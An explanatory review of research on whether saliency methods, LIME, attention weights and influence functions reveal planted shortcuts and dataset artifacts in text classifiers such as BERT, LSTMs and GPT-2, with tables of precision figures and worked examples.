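| Integrated gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 | 0.71–0.79 |
| LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |

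On BERT, the L2 norm of the plain gradient beat every other method except the L1 norm, which did equally well. The L2 norm's precision was between 0.87 and 1.0 in all nine settings, and its mean rank was never worse than 2. Its precision was lowest for the token-in-context shortcut in IMDB, where the texts are longest, and most methods did worse on longer texts.

The same L2 norm did badly on the LSTM, where its precision fell to about 0.5 with two-token shortcuts. In IMDB, a reader would have to go down the ranking 22 tokens on average to find both words of a token-in-context shortcut, and 50 tokens for an ordered pair. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because of its residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged, but they didn't test this explanation.

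On the LSTM, gradient times input found the single-token shortcut every time in all three datasets. For the token-in-context shortcut, its precision dropped to 0.76 in SST2 and 0.35 in IMDB, where its mean rank of 212 was worse than the 161 of a random ranking. It performed poorly throughout on BERT.

No method stands out for the LSTM. Gradient times input, LIME and integrated gradients all average between 0.82 and 0.88 over the nine settings, with integrated gradients from a zero baseline slightly ahead. A developer can't assume that a method that does well on one architecture will do well on another, or that a method that finds single words will also find a pair of words.

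### The settings of integrated gradients and LIME

For integrated gradients on BERT, precision depended heavily on the baseline. On single tokens in IMDB, it was 0.99 with the mask token, 0.59 with a zero vector and 0.28 with the padding token. On single tokens in SST2, padding was the best of the three at 0.79, but it fell to 0.14 on ordered pairs in the same dataset. So a developer who chose the baseline by testing it on single tokens could have picked the worst one for pairs.

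Using more points on the path helped very little. With a zero baseline, 1,000 points gave BERT the same precision as 100, and the same as gradient times input, which uses only one point.

Integrated gradients performed worse in most settings when used to explain the probability instead of the logit. With the mask baseline, precision on single tokens in the Toxicity data fell from about 0.7 to below 0.3. The choice hardly mattered for the plain gradient, as expected with two classes.

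LIME's precision depended on how many samples it used. On BERT, its precision on single tokens in the Toxicity data was 0.67 with 100 samples, 0.98 with 1,000 and 1.00 with 3,000. For ordered pairs in IMDB, precision rose from 0.44 to 0.70 to 0.71. More samples helped less for token in context in the Toxicity data, where precision rose only from 0.54 to 0.59. Precision also depended on how LIME hid words. For token in context in SST2, it was 0.88 when LIME replaced words with the unknown-word token and 0.62 with the mask token. Deleting words was usually worse than replacing them, but on the LSTM it was better for token in context in the Toxicity data (0.96 against 0.85).

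### How to turn a gradient into one score

The largest gap in precision on BERT is between two versions of the same gradient method. Taking the L2 norm of each token's gradient (768 numbers) gave a precision of at least 0.87, while averaging those numbers gave between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on the setting and on whether the score explained the logit or the probability. Both versions used the same model and gradients, so the averaging caused the low precision, but a developer who had tried only the mean would have blamed the gradient.

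The argument over whether to use the L2 norm or the mean goes back to *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* by Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020). They scored methods on several properties, including agreement with words that people had marked as important and the drop in performance when the top-ranked words are masked, and then averaged the results. On BERT, gradient times input did far better with the L2 norm (0.68 to 0.80 on three tasks) than with the mean (0.31 to 0.43). The two were nearly equal for the plain gradient. They conjectured that averaging so many numbers smooths out the differences between words.

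Pezeshkpour and colleagues cited this work when they chose the mean for the plain gradient. They also preferred the mean because, unlike the L2 norm, it has a sign. The choice was defensible on the 2020 figures. But a method can score reasonably well on an average over several properties even if it is bad at ranking the decisive word first, which is what planted shortcuts test.

The mean ranks suggest that the sign of the score causes much of the trouble. For the single-token shortcut in IMDB, the averaged gradient ranked the planted word first in 41% of reviews. A random ranking reached the word after 120 tokens on average, which implies reviews of about 240 tokens. The word's mean rank would therefore have been about 72 if it had landed at random in the other 59% of reviews, and about 142 if it had always landed last in them. The actual mean rank was 132. This check is rough because the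 random figure comes from the LSTM, and BERT divides text into tokens differently, but it suggests that the planted word usually had an extreme score, often with the wrong sign.

A developer who looked at both ends of the ranking would probably have noticed the shortcut more often than a precision of 0.41 implies. The L2 norm avoids the problem because it is never negative.

The same problem may explain why gradient times input did so badly on BERT. Bastings and colleagues computed it as a dot product, which sums signed numbers and so ranks words exactly as their mean would. They didn't try the L2 version that had done well for Atanasova and colleagues. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) uses that version, citing the 2020 study as its reason. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes a norm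 as the common choice for the plain gradient.

### The earlier result of 12 to 13%

Pezeshkpour and colleagues had also planted shortcuts, and reached a much more negative conclusion. They added "dragon" to positive reviews and "lizard" to negative ones in 30% of the SST training examples. The gradient ranked the planted word first in only 12.1% of cases, and integrated gradients did so in 13.5%. Their own method, which searches influential training examples for important words, did much better. Bastings and colleagues attribute the low figures to the use of the mean.

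That is probably part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the gradient themselves, it still found the single token in SST2 about 41% of the time, roughly three times as often.

The experiments also differed in how they set the labels. Pezeshkpour and colleagues inserted "dragon" only where the review was already positive, so the planted word always agreed with the rest of the text. A model could learn to use "dragon" and still rely more on a word like "superb". An explanation that ranked "superb" first would have been correct, but the test would have counted it as a failure. Bastings and colleagues avoided this by making the label depend only on the shortcut. They also tried test examples in which the shortcut always contradicted the original label, and got very similar results.

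### What the test leaves out

Precision measures whether the right tokens rank highest, but a reader may still be unable to work out the rule from them. For an ordered pair, a perfect heatmap highlights the same two words whichever label the model predicts, so it doesn't show that their order matters. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that scores for single tokens don't reveal the model's logic or the interactions between features. In their 2022 summary, they propose combining the scores from many inputs to help developers notice patterns, but the precision figures don't measure how well that would work.

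The test also covers only models that use the shortcut, so it measures how well a method confirms a suspected artifact but gives little evidence about whether the method would wrongly flag a model that ignores it. The lone tokens appear in texts where they have no bearing on the label, so scores for them could have shown whether a method simply highlights odd-looking words, but the study reports none.

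All the results come from one training run per setting, so a gap such as 0.77 against 0.78 is too small to be meaningful. The advantage of the L2 norm over the mean on BERT is much more reliable, since it is large and appears in all nine settings. Bastings and colleagues also note that different shortcuts, or models of another size, might give different results. They therefore recommend the L2 norm only for checking BERT classifiers that take a single text as input, which excludes natural language inference, where the input is a pair of sentences.

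### Later tests on other models

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the protocol on a large language model in 2025 or 2026. The closest later experiment uses GPT-2, a model from 2019. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted actors' names in IMDB reviews, with one name appearing only in positive training reviews and another only in negative ones. These names are a more realistic cue than a nonsense word, and they were also rarer. When they appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews, replacing the original actor's name with the one from negative reviews cut accuracy on positive reviews from 84% to 54%.

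Eshuijs and colleagues then inserted either the "bad" actor or a random name into the same 1,000 positive reviews, and measured how well each method's scores separated the two. LIME separated them better than integrated gradients at every shortcut frequency they tried, and so did a new method that traces the decision through the model's attention heads. This comparison partly fills the gap in the earlier test, because a method that highlighted every name would fail. However, they ignored the sign of the scores, so a strong score with the wrong sign still counted as a detection. They also didn't test the L2 norm of the gradient, so their results don't show whether its success on BERT carries over even to GPT-2.

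In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) tested six larger models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They put the decisive evidence in the prompt rather than in the training data. In one task, most of the worked examples fit two rules. Turning "aa" into "aaaa", for instance, could mean adding two letters or doubling the number. A single example, turning "vvv" into "vvvvv", shows that the rule is to add two letters. They tested whether an explanation would give that example the highest score.

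Erasing parts of the prompt worked best, but this was almost guaranteed because the task can't be solved without the decisive example. Among the gradient methods, the L1 norm of the plain gradient often beat integrated gradients with a zero baseline, much as it had on BERT. But no method was reliable across tasks and models, and gradient methods generally did worse on larger models. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the models on each task and counted only questions that the models answered correctly, so the models are unlikely to have missed the evidence.

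Work from 2026 on newer models mostly uses tests without a known correct answer. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) evaluates explanations of models such as Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 by zeroing the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens and measuring how much the probability of the correct next token falls. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies deletion and related tests to six models and seven prompts. Missingness bias can distort both evaluations. A planted shortcut avoids that problem, and the protocol should work on any model developers can fine-tune. The original experiments, on much smaller models, took 35 hours on a four-core accelerator.

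## Do attention weights show which words a model relied on?

Making a heatmap from attention weights takes less computation than using gradients or LIME, because a model with attention already computes the weights when it makes a prediction. Each weight is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much one token contributes to a weighted average inside the network. The weights in each average add up to 1, which makes them easy to read as shares of importance, but whether that reading is right depends on what the network is averaging.

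### From query and key to weighted sum

An attention layer receives one vector per token and multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query of the token it is updating with the keys of the tokens it can draw on. The closer the match, the more of that token's value goes into the result. If qᵢ is the query of token i, and kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value of token j, the layer computes

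sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d,

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ),

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ,

where d is the length of the key vectors. The second formula, called the softmax, turns the scores sᵢⱼ into positive weights αᵢⱼ that add up to 1. The output yᵢ is the weighted sum of the values.

BERT and similar networks run several attention computations, called heads, in parallel in every layer. BERT-base has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 weights for every pair of tokens. Anyone who wants one score per word has to pick a head or average across heads.

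Suppose an attention head attends to "superb", "film" and a full stop, with scores of 1, 0 and 2. The softmax gives weights of 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67, so a heatmap would highlight the full stop. Now suppose the value of "superb" would add 4 to the logit for "positive" at a weight of 1, and the other two values add nothing. The head then raises the logit by about 1, all of it from "superb". The weight on the full stop matters only because it leaves less weight for the other words. Without the full stop, "superb" would get a weight of 0.73 and the logit would rise by about 2.9.

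*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) found that BERT behaves much like this on 992 extracts from Wikipedia. The separator token that BERT adds after each passage gets very large weights, but its value vectors are short, and they tend to be shortest where the weights are largest (a rank correlation of −0.69). Heads apparently attend to the separator when they contribute little to the output. BERT also reduces the influence of common words by giving them shorter vectors, while the weights are almost unrelated to word frequency.

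Kobayashi and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone. That would correct the heatmap in the example. But a long vector can still be irrelevant to the label, so length doesn't measure evidence for a prediction either.

### Weights on mixtures of words

In deeper layers, each vector mixes information from several words. Suppose that after the first layer, the vector at the full stop is 80% "superb". If the second layer puts a weight of 0.9 on the full stop and 0.1 on "superb", the heatmap gives "superb" a score of 0.1, but the word's actual share of the new mixture is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.82.

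*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) measured how much BERT mixes information from different tokens. A token's share of the vector at its own position falls steadily with depth but usually remains the largest single share, so heatmaps from deep layers are blurred but still carry some information about individual tokens.

Brunner and colleagues also proved that different weights can produce exactly the same output whenever a text has sufficiently more tokens than a value vector has numbers (64 in BERT). For example, if the values of three tokens are the single numbers 4, 2 and 0, weights of (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) both give an output of 2, but only a heatmap of the second set would highlight the middle token. When they subtracted the part of BERT's weights that cancels out in this way, the peak on the separator in the middle layers disappeared.

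However, the model computes only one of these sets of weights for a given input. A dispute that began in 2019 centered on whether the existence of the other sets discredits the one the model computed.

### The dispute of 2019

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of importance, and that different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested this on film reviews, news, medical notes, question answering and natural language inference. Their main model was an LSTM that reads the text in both directions and outputs a vector for each word, followed by a single attention layer that takes a weighted average of those vectors.

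To check the first property, they ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient, and by how much the output changed when they removed the word. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. On long film reviews, the average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37, which means that, ignoring ties, the two rankings agreed on the order of about 68% of word pairs, compared with 50% by chance. On messages about baseball and hockey, τ was only about 0.1.

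When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a layer that handles each word separately, τ on the film reviews rose to about 0.65. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from the LSTM, which mixes information from other words into each vector before the attention layer weights it.

They acknowledged that gradients are not ground truth and that a long tail of unimportant words could lower τ. Such noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leaving words out, but that agreement was generally much higher. Attention might still agree well with the other measures on the top few words, which matter most to someone looking for an artifact.

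For the second property, they kept the trained model and its word vectors fixed and changed only the weights. Randomly shuffling the weights for one negative film review typically changed the output by 0.006. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01, and often found some that were almost entirely different. In the same review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternatives highlighted "was", but the predicted probability of a positive review was 0.01 with both.

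The exception was the hospital notes of patients whom the model classed as diabetic. Different weights did change those predictions, probably because a few words indicate diabetes very reliably. The same might happen with an artifact that consists of one highly predictive word.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the experiments with alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network, so it would not have produced the weights that someone inserts afterwards. The average review in their data has 179 tokens, which the classifier reduces to one number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same result. In their view, attention can provide one explanation without being the only possible one.

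They proposed retraining the LSTM with all attention weights equal, to see whether the task needed attention at all. They also proposed using the LSTM's attention weights in a simpler model that processes each word without its context. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help that model. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and equal 1 for a perfect classifier.

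| Task | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | Word-by-word model, equal weights | Word-by-word model, its own learned weights | Word-by-word model, the LSTM's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 |
| Short film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 |
| Long film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 |

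On two news tasks, giving every word equal attention lowered the LSTM's score by less than one point, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both tasks. If a model hardly needs attention, shuffling the weights will do little harm. That weakens the case against attention on those tasks, but it also means a heatmap of the weights would reveal little about how the model made its predictions.

The LSTM's weights helped the word-by-word model on all four remaining tasks, and helped it more than the weights that model learned. The LSTM's weights therefore contain information about which words are useful for the task. This doesn't show that the LSTM relied on those words, because the test measures how well a different model performs.

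Another test repeated the training with eight random seeds. Attention on the short film reviews stayed fairly stable, but for patients without diabetes it varied widely from run to run. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that attention can also be trained to mislead on some tasks, although the word-by-word model usually performed poorly when guided by the resulting weights.

*Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) concluded that the answer depends on whether an explanation has to be faithful or only plausible, and cautioned against looking to attention for the one faithful explanation. Developers hunting for artifacts need faithfulness, and by that standard the paper disagrees less with *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) than the titles suggest. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants faithful word scores should prefer attention to saliency methods, which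 were designed to provide them.

### Attention on a known cue

None of these tests had a known correct answer. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, created one by planting an artifact in beer reviews. They gave 12,000 reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Only the articles then carried information about the label. An LSTM with attention, much like the one in the 2019 dispute, reached over 97% accuracy, so it must have used the articles.

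In the first run, articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. Zhou and colleagues then built two harder datasets in which only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. In the other half, they changed all the articles to "a" or "the" at random. The table gives the average share of attention over 11 training runs, with the standard deviation.

| Articles that carry the label | Attention on them | Their share of words | Attention on the other articles | Their share of words |
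|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.3% ± 2.4 | 7.9% | none present | none present |
| First half only | 15.9% ± 25.7 | 4.1% | 5.9% ± 4.0 | 3.8% |
| Second half only | 12.0% ± 8.4 | 3.8% | 12.6% ± 9.3 | 4.1% |

When the cue was in the second half, the irrelevant articles got as much attention as the relevant ones. When it was in the first half, one run put nearly all its attention on the right articles, but the other runs did not show this pattern. Every model had learned the task, so a developer who trained only once could have seen either an accurate heatmap or a useless one, and could not have used accuracy to tell which.

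The LSTM's memory probably explains much of this. After reading "the", the network can carry that information to the vectors of later words, where the attention layer can pick it up almost anywhere. Zhou and colleagues did not test this explanation. They did try models that first select a few words and hide the rest from the classifier. Nearly all of these models selected articles, so the cue was not especially hard to find.

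### When the pattern of weights carries the label

*Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (Bai, Liang et al., 2021) describes another way in which attention can highlight the wrong words. For example, a classifier's attention layer might highlight the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one. The later layers can then predict the label from the position of the highlighted word, whatever that word means. Bai and colleagues call this a combinatorial shortcut. It comes from how the attention layer and the later layers interact rather than from a dataset artifact, so it can arise even if the dataset is flawless.

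They tested for it by adding the same four meaningless tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", to every film review. The attention layer computed its query from the whole review but could put weight only on these four tokens and the first five tokens of the text. When a simple sum followed the attention layer, "A" received 68.0% of the attention in positive reviews but only 0.1% in negative ones, where "B", "C" and "D" together received 93.4%. The attention layer had evidently computed the sentiment itself and was passing it on through its choice of token.

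The set-up strongly encouraged this because the attention layer could not attend to most of the informative words. The experiment proves that the mechanism is possible but doesn't measure how common it is in ordinary classifiers.

Bai and colleagues also tried two remedies. The first was to train the later layers with random attention weights, freeze those layers, and only then train the attention layer, so that the two couldn't learn to pass information through the pattern of weights. This cut the share of attention on the four tokens to 6.9% for positive reviews and 20.6% for negative ones. The second was to weight each training example by P(y)/P(y|m), where y is the label and m the pattern of attention, so that examples count less when the pattern predicts their label. This brought both shares below 7%, but they stayed at about 20% when the network after the attention layer was more complex.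 Both remedies change how the model is trained, so neither can correct the heatmap of an existing model.

### Attention in large language models

The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) described the debate as unlikely to end soon. In 2025 and 2026, researchers have mostly turned to studying which attention heads are informative and how to check them. Raw or averaged attention remains an unreliable guide to which words a model relied on.

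Basu and Chakraborty (*ICE*, 2026) tested seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They deleted all but the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest, then checked whether this preserved the model's prediction better than keeping 50 random selections of the same size. On short film reviews, attention beat the random selections 45% to 68% of the time, depending on the model, and did better than gradients.

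Whether attention beat random selection could depend on how the other words were removed. On natural language inference, the words selected by attention in Llama-3.2 beat random selections 86.4% of the time when the other words were deleted, but only 42.6% of the time when they were replaced with words from other examples. For Qwen 2.5, the figure was about 77% with both methods. In 5 of 28 comparisons, switching methods changed whether attention passed the threshold for being better than chance.

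Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, directly raised the attention weights that small language models give to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16 to 24%. They found no overall improvement in predictions and concluded that attention mostly describes what a model does without determining it. The evidence is thin, though, because the average weight rose only from about 0.011 to 0.013 or 0.014, they confirmed the increase only at short distances, and they ran the Llama models with just two seeds.

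Attention looks more useful when experiments determine which heads to trust. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, blocked random parts of a model's prompt, recorded how the probability of its answer changed, and learned a coefficient θ for each head from the results. The score of a token is then

Σ θₕ × (attention from head h to the token),

summed over all the heads in all the layers. Learning the coefficients took about 64,000 runs of the model, but each new explanation then costs less than one run. On Llama-3.1, Phi-3.5 and a small DeepSeek reasoning model, these scores predicted the effect of removing text about as well as a linear formula fitted separately to each example with many removals, as in LIME. A plain average over heads did quite poorly on Phi-3.5.

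So the weights do contain information about what a model uses, but extracting it requires interventions. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) takes a similar approach with a model that reasons about images, using 1,152 attention values for each image region. Its method learns only from examples that the model answered correctly. This could make it less useful for finding shortcuts, because those examples exclude cases where a shortcut led to a wrong answer. Neither method has been tried on a planted artifact.

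The most direct evidence on shortcuts comes from an experiment in which Eshuijs and colleagues planted actors' names in film reviews. They swapped the outputs of individual parts of GPT-2 and traced much of the names' effect to a few attention heads in the late layers. The most important head gave more attention to the planted names than to random ones. Their scoring method selects heads that push the output strongly towards one label. For each token, it multiplies the attention weight by the label information the head would pass on from that token. A full stop with a large weight but no label information would therefore score zero. Disabling these heads reduced the average accuracy loss caused by misleading names from 30 percentage points to 6.

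The method still can't undo the mixing of words in earlier layers. For a rating of "4/10", it scores "10" higher than "4" because the model can interpret the rating only after processing both numbers. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that when a model does process a sentence properly, the label information may collect at the final full stop. A highlight there would show where the information ended up, but not which words it came from.

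## Can influence functions reveal artifacts that word highlights miss?

Saliency, LIME and attention can only highlight words in the input that the model is classifying. This seriously limits their use for finding the word-overlap shortcut in natural language inference. Every word of a HANS hypothesis also occurs in its premise, so a heatmap marks shared words whether or not the model relies on overlap. Influence functions instead identify the training examples that most affected a prediction. If a model calls a pair of sentences an entailment because their words overlap, those examples should also have a lot of overlap, and a person who reads them might notice.

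### The influence score

Influence functions estimate how the model's loss on a test input would change if one training example were missing. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on an example z. Retraining without the training example would measure the change directly, but doing this for each of 10,000 examples would take 10,000 training runs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a formula from robust statistics that estimates the change in three steps, without retraining.

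1. Upweight one example. Training finds the parameters θ̂ that minimise J(θ), the average loss over n examples. If the example z gets a little extra weight ε, training minimises J(θ) + ε L(z, θ) instead.
2. Estimate how the parameters move. The gradient of this new sum must be zero at its minimum. The gradient of J was zero at θ̂, and after a small move Δ it is about HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. So HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, which gives Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).
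3. Apply the chain rule. The test loss changes by its own gradient times Δ, so its rate of change with ε is

I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

Deleting z amounts to setting ε = −1/n, so the test loss should change by about −I/n. An example is influential if its gradient lines up with the test input's gradient after H⁻¹ gives more weight to parameter directions that the rest of the data constrain less.

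A model with one parameter shows the arithmetic. Suppose it predicts the same number θ for every example and its loss on a value z is ½(θ − z)², so the best θ is the average of the training values. Suppose also that there are ten training values with an average of 3, and one of them is 12. The Hessian is 1 and the gradient for that value is 3 − 12 = −9, so the estimated effect of deleting it is to move θ by −9/10 = −0.9, to 2.1. The true new average is 2. For a test value of 1, the formula predicts that the loss will fall by 1.8, but it falls by 1.5. The error shrinks as the dataset grows, because each example then moves the parameters less.

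### Convexity, damping and cost

The derivation assumes that J is strictly convex, with a single lowest point and upward curvature in every direction. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters meets this condition, but neural networks generally don't. A network can have many minima, so retraining it without one example may lead to quite different parameters. Its loss may also be flat or curve downwards in some directions. H⁻¹ divides by the curvature, so a flat direction means dividing by zero.

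The usual remedy is damping, which replaces H with H + λI, adding a constant λ to the curvature in every direction. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, used λ = 0.003 for BERT. This hardly affects a direction with a curvature of 1, but for a curvature of 0.001 it cuts the multiplier from 1,000 to 250. Damping therefore affects which examples rank highest. Han and colleagues chose λ so that the computation would converge in a reasonable time, which doesn't guarantee an accurate ranking.

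The full Hessian of a model like BERT, with 110 million parameters, would have about 10¹⁶ entries. Koh and Liang's method multiplies the Hessian by a vector without computing the full matrix, in roughly the time it takes to compute a gradient. It repeats this on small random samples of the data to approximate H⁻¹∇L(z_test). It computes this approximation once for each test input, then multiplies it by the gradient of every training example. Even with 8 of BERT's 12 layers frozen and only 10,000 training examples, Han and colleagues needed about ten minutes per test input.

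### Influential examples for BERT

Han and colleagues trained BERT on sentiment analysis and natural language inference, with 10,000 examples for each. They computed the test loss using the model's predicted label and reversed the sign of the influence score, so a positive score means that a training example supports the prediction. To check the ranking of training examples, they deleted a tenth of the training data in four different ways, retrained the model with five random seeds, and recorded how its confidence in the prediction changed.

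| Deleted tenth of the training data | Sentiment: change in confidence (points) | Inference: change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Most supportive | −6.00 | −11.62 |
| Most opposed | +0.17 | +2.01 |
| Scores nearest zero | −1.30 | +1.01 |
| Random | −1.67 | +0.13 |

The most supportive examples clearly mattered, especially in inference. The evidence for the opposed examples is weaker, because their effect was smaller than the variation between seeds in sentiment (±0.50 points) and only slightly larger in inference (±1.44 points). The test also deleted 1,000 examples at a time, so it doesn't establish that the few top-ranked examples a developer would read are the right ones.

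Han and colleagues then compared influence with gradient times input. They deleted a word from the test input, recomputed the influence scores, and counted how many of the ten most influential training examples stayed on the list. If both methods identify the same evidence, deleting the word with the highest saliency should change the list most. This held for sentiment analysis, where 65% of the examples stayed after they deleted that word, compared with 84% after they deleted a word of median saliency. It did not hold for natural language inference, where 46% stayed after they deleted the word with the highest saliency, but only 33% after they deleted the word with the lowest.

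Han and colleagues' explanation is that highlights suit tasks that depend on individual words, while natural language inference depends on relations between words. This is plausible, but the saliency scores may instead have been poor, since gradient times input did badly on BERT in the planted-shortcut tests by Bastings and colleagues. The L2 norm of the gradient might have agreed better with influence, but Han and colleagues didn't try it.

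### Word overlap among the influential examples

One HANS example pairs "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" with "The secretary encouraged the manager", and the model correctly answered "entailment". The training examples that most supported this answer included a pair of identical sentences and the pair "Inverse price caps" and "Inward caps on price". Neither pair involves managers or the passive voice, but the sentences in each share most of their words. Han and colleagues suspected that the model had reached the right answer through word overlap, which its accuracy could not have revealed.

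To put a number on this, they took each test input and fitted a curve to all the training examples,

overlap = a + bs + cs²,

where s is an example's standardised influence score. The coefficient c is positive if overlap is high at both ends of the ranking. Both ends matter because a training pair that has high overlap but isn't an entailment counts against the shortcut, and so should strongly oppose the prediction.

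The average c was 3.28 × 10⁻³ for HANS inputs that the model classified as entailment, 3.30 × 10⁻³ for those it classified as non-entailment, and 0.65 × 10⁻³ for 50 ordinary MNLI examples. If overlap runs from 0 to 1, the HANS averages add about 8 percentage points of overlap for training examples whose influence is five standard deviations from the mean, and the MNLI average adds less than 2.

Han and colleagues also negated the hypotheses of HANS entailments by hand, for example by changing "saw the professor" to "did not see the professor". This changed the correct label to non-entailment, for which negation is a known cue. The average coefficient for overlap fell from 3.05 × 10⁻³ to 0.53 × 10⁻³, while the coefficient for negation rose from −1.13 × 10⁻³ to 0.27 × 10⁻³. They concluded that the two artifacts compete within the model.

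However, the nearly identical averages for the two predicted labels complicate this result. Han and colleagues infer that the model still recognises the overlap when it answers "non-entailment". But all HANS inputs have complete overlap, and training examples that resemble an input in an obvious way may have similar gradients even if the resemblance doesn't decide the label. Han and colleagues warn that finding an artifact among the influential examples is "necessary but not sufficient" for concluding that the model exploited it. Their measure can also only confirm a suspected artifact, because someone has to think of overlap before measuring it.

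### Highlighting words inside training examples

Reading influential examples is slow when each is a film review of several hundred words. Pezeshkpour and colleagues therefore proposed training-feature attribution, which highlights words inside the influential training examples. In its simplest form it treats the influence score as the output to explain. For a training example with input x and label y, the gradient

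∇ₓ I((x, y), z_test)

measures how a small change to each word would change the example's influence. Koh and Liang had already derived this gradient, and used it to make invisible changes to training images that caused a network to misclassify a chosen test image.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) works through a case simple enough to solve exactly. The correct rule is y = x₁ + x₂, but every training point lies on the x₁ axis except (0, c), so only that point carries information about x₂. For the test point (0, t), a linear model with a penalty λ on large coefficients predicts tc²/(c² + λ). Instance attribution traces this entire prediction to (0, c), and training-feature attribution traces it further, to that point's second coordinate. In the paper's image experiments, training-feature attribution also exposed a shortcut based on a red patch. The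 patch was missing from the test image, so no heatmap of that image could have marked it.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues replaced full influence functions with two ways of choosing training examples with less computation. One was relative influence, a variant of influence functions, computed only for BERT's last layer. The other was similarity between the model's representations of the training and test inputs. Similarity had already done surprisingly well in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues, 2021), where it retrieved different examples than gradient-based methods did, but with similarly desirable characteristics.

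They combined these with three ways of choosing words: the gradient, integrated gradients, and a simple classifier that learns which words separate the most influential examples from the least influential. For film reviews, the gradient methods took the top word from each training example in the most supportive and most opposed 10%, then ranked those words by frequency. They checked whether a number from 1 to 10 reached the top five words for each of 100 reviews that contained a rating. For HANS, they used inputs that the model had misclassified as entailment, and checked whether the top word in a retrieved training example occurred in both its premise and its hypothesis.

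| Method | Film reviews: rating in top five (%) | HANS: top word is shared (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.7 | 16.7 |
| Gradient on the test input | 64 | not applicable |
| Integrated gradients on the test input | 78 | not applicable |
| Relative influence alone | 0 | 32.0 |
| Relative influence + gradient | 98 | 37.9 |
| Relative influence + integrated gradients | 78 | 39.5 |
| Relative influence + classifier | 48 | not reported |
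| Similarity + gradient | 84 | 71.6 |
| Similarity + integrated gradients | 53 | 80.9 |
| Similarity + classifier | 99 | not reported |

The best hybrids beat word highlights on the test input, but several details weaken the result. Relative influence alone scored 0% because the scoring counted every word of a retrieved review equally, which favours common words. A person reading the same reviews might well have noticed the ratings. The hybrids scored from 48% to 99%, and the classifier was the best choice with similarity but the worst with relative influence. A developer who didn't already know the artifact could not have known which hybrid to choose.

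The ratings also decided fewer predictions than the detection rates suggest. Replacing each rating with the most extreme opposite one reversed only 38% of predictions, so a method that lists the rating for 99% of reviews must list it for many where it didn't decide the prediction. The other predictions may still have depended partly on the rating, since the probabilities fell too.

On HANS, highlighting words added only 6 to 8 points to relative influence. Switching to similarity gave a much larger gain, but the published results include no similarity baseline without highlights. Training examples similar to HANS inputs may have more overlap, in which case almost any highlighted word would count as a success.

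Both tests used a validation set in which every input contained the artifact. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call the need for such a set the biggest caveat to their approach. A developer needs some idea of what might be wrong before building one, unless the model's known mistakes happen to provide such a set.

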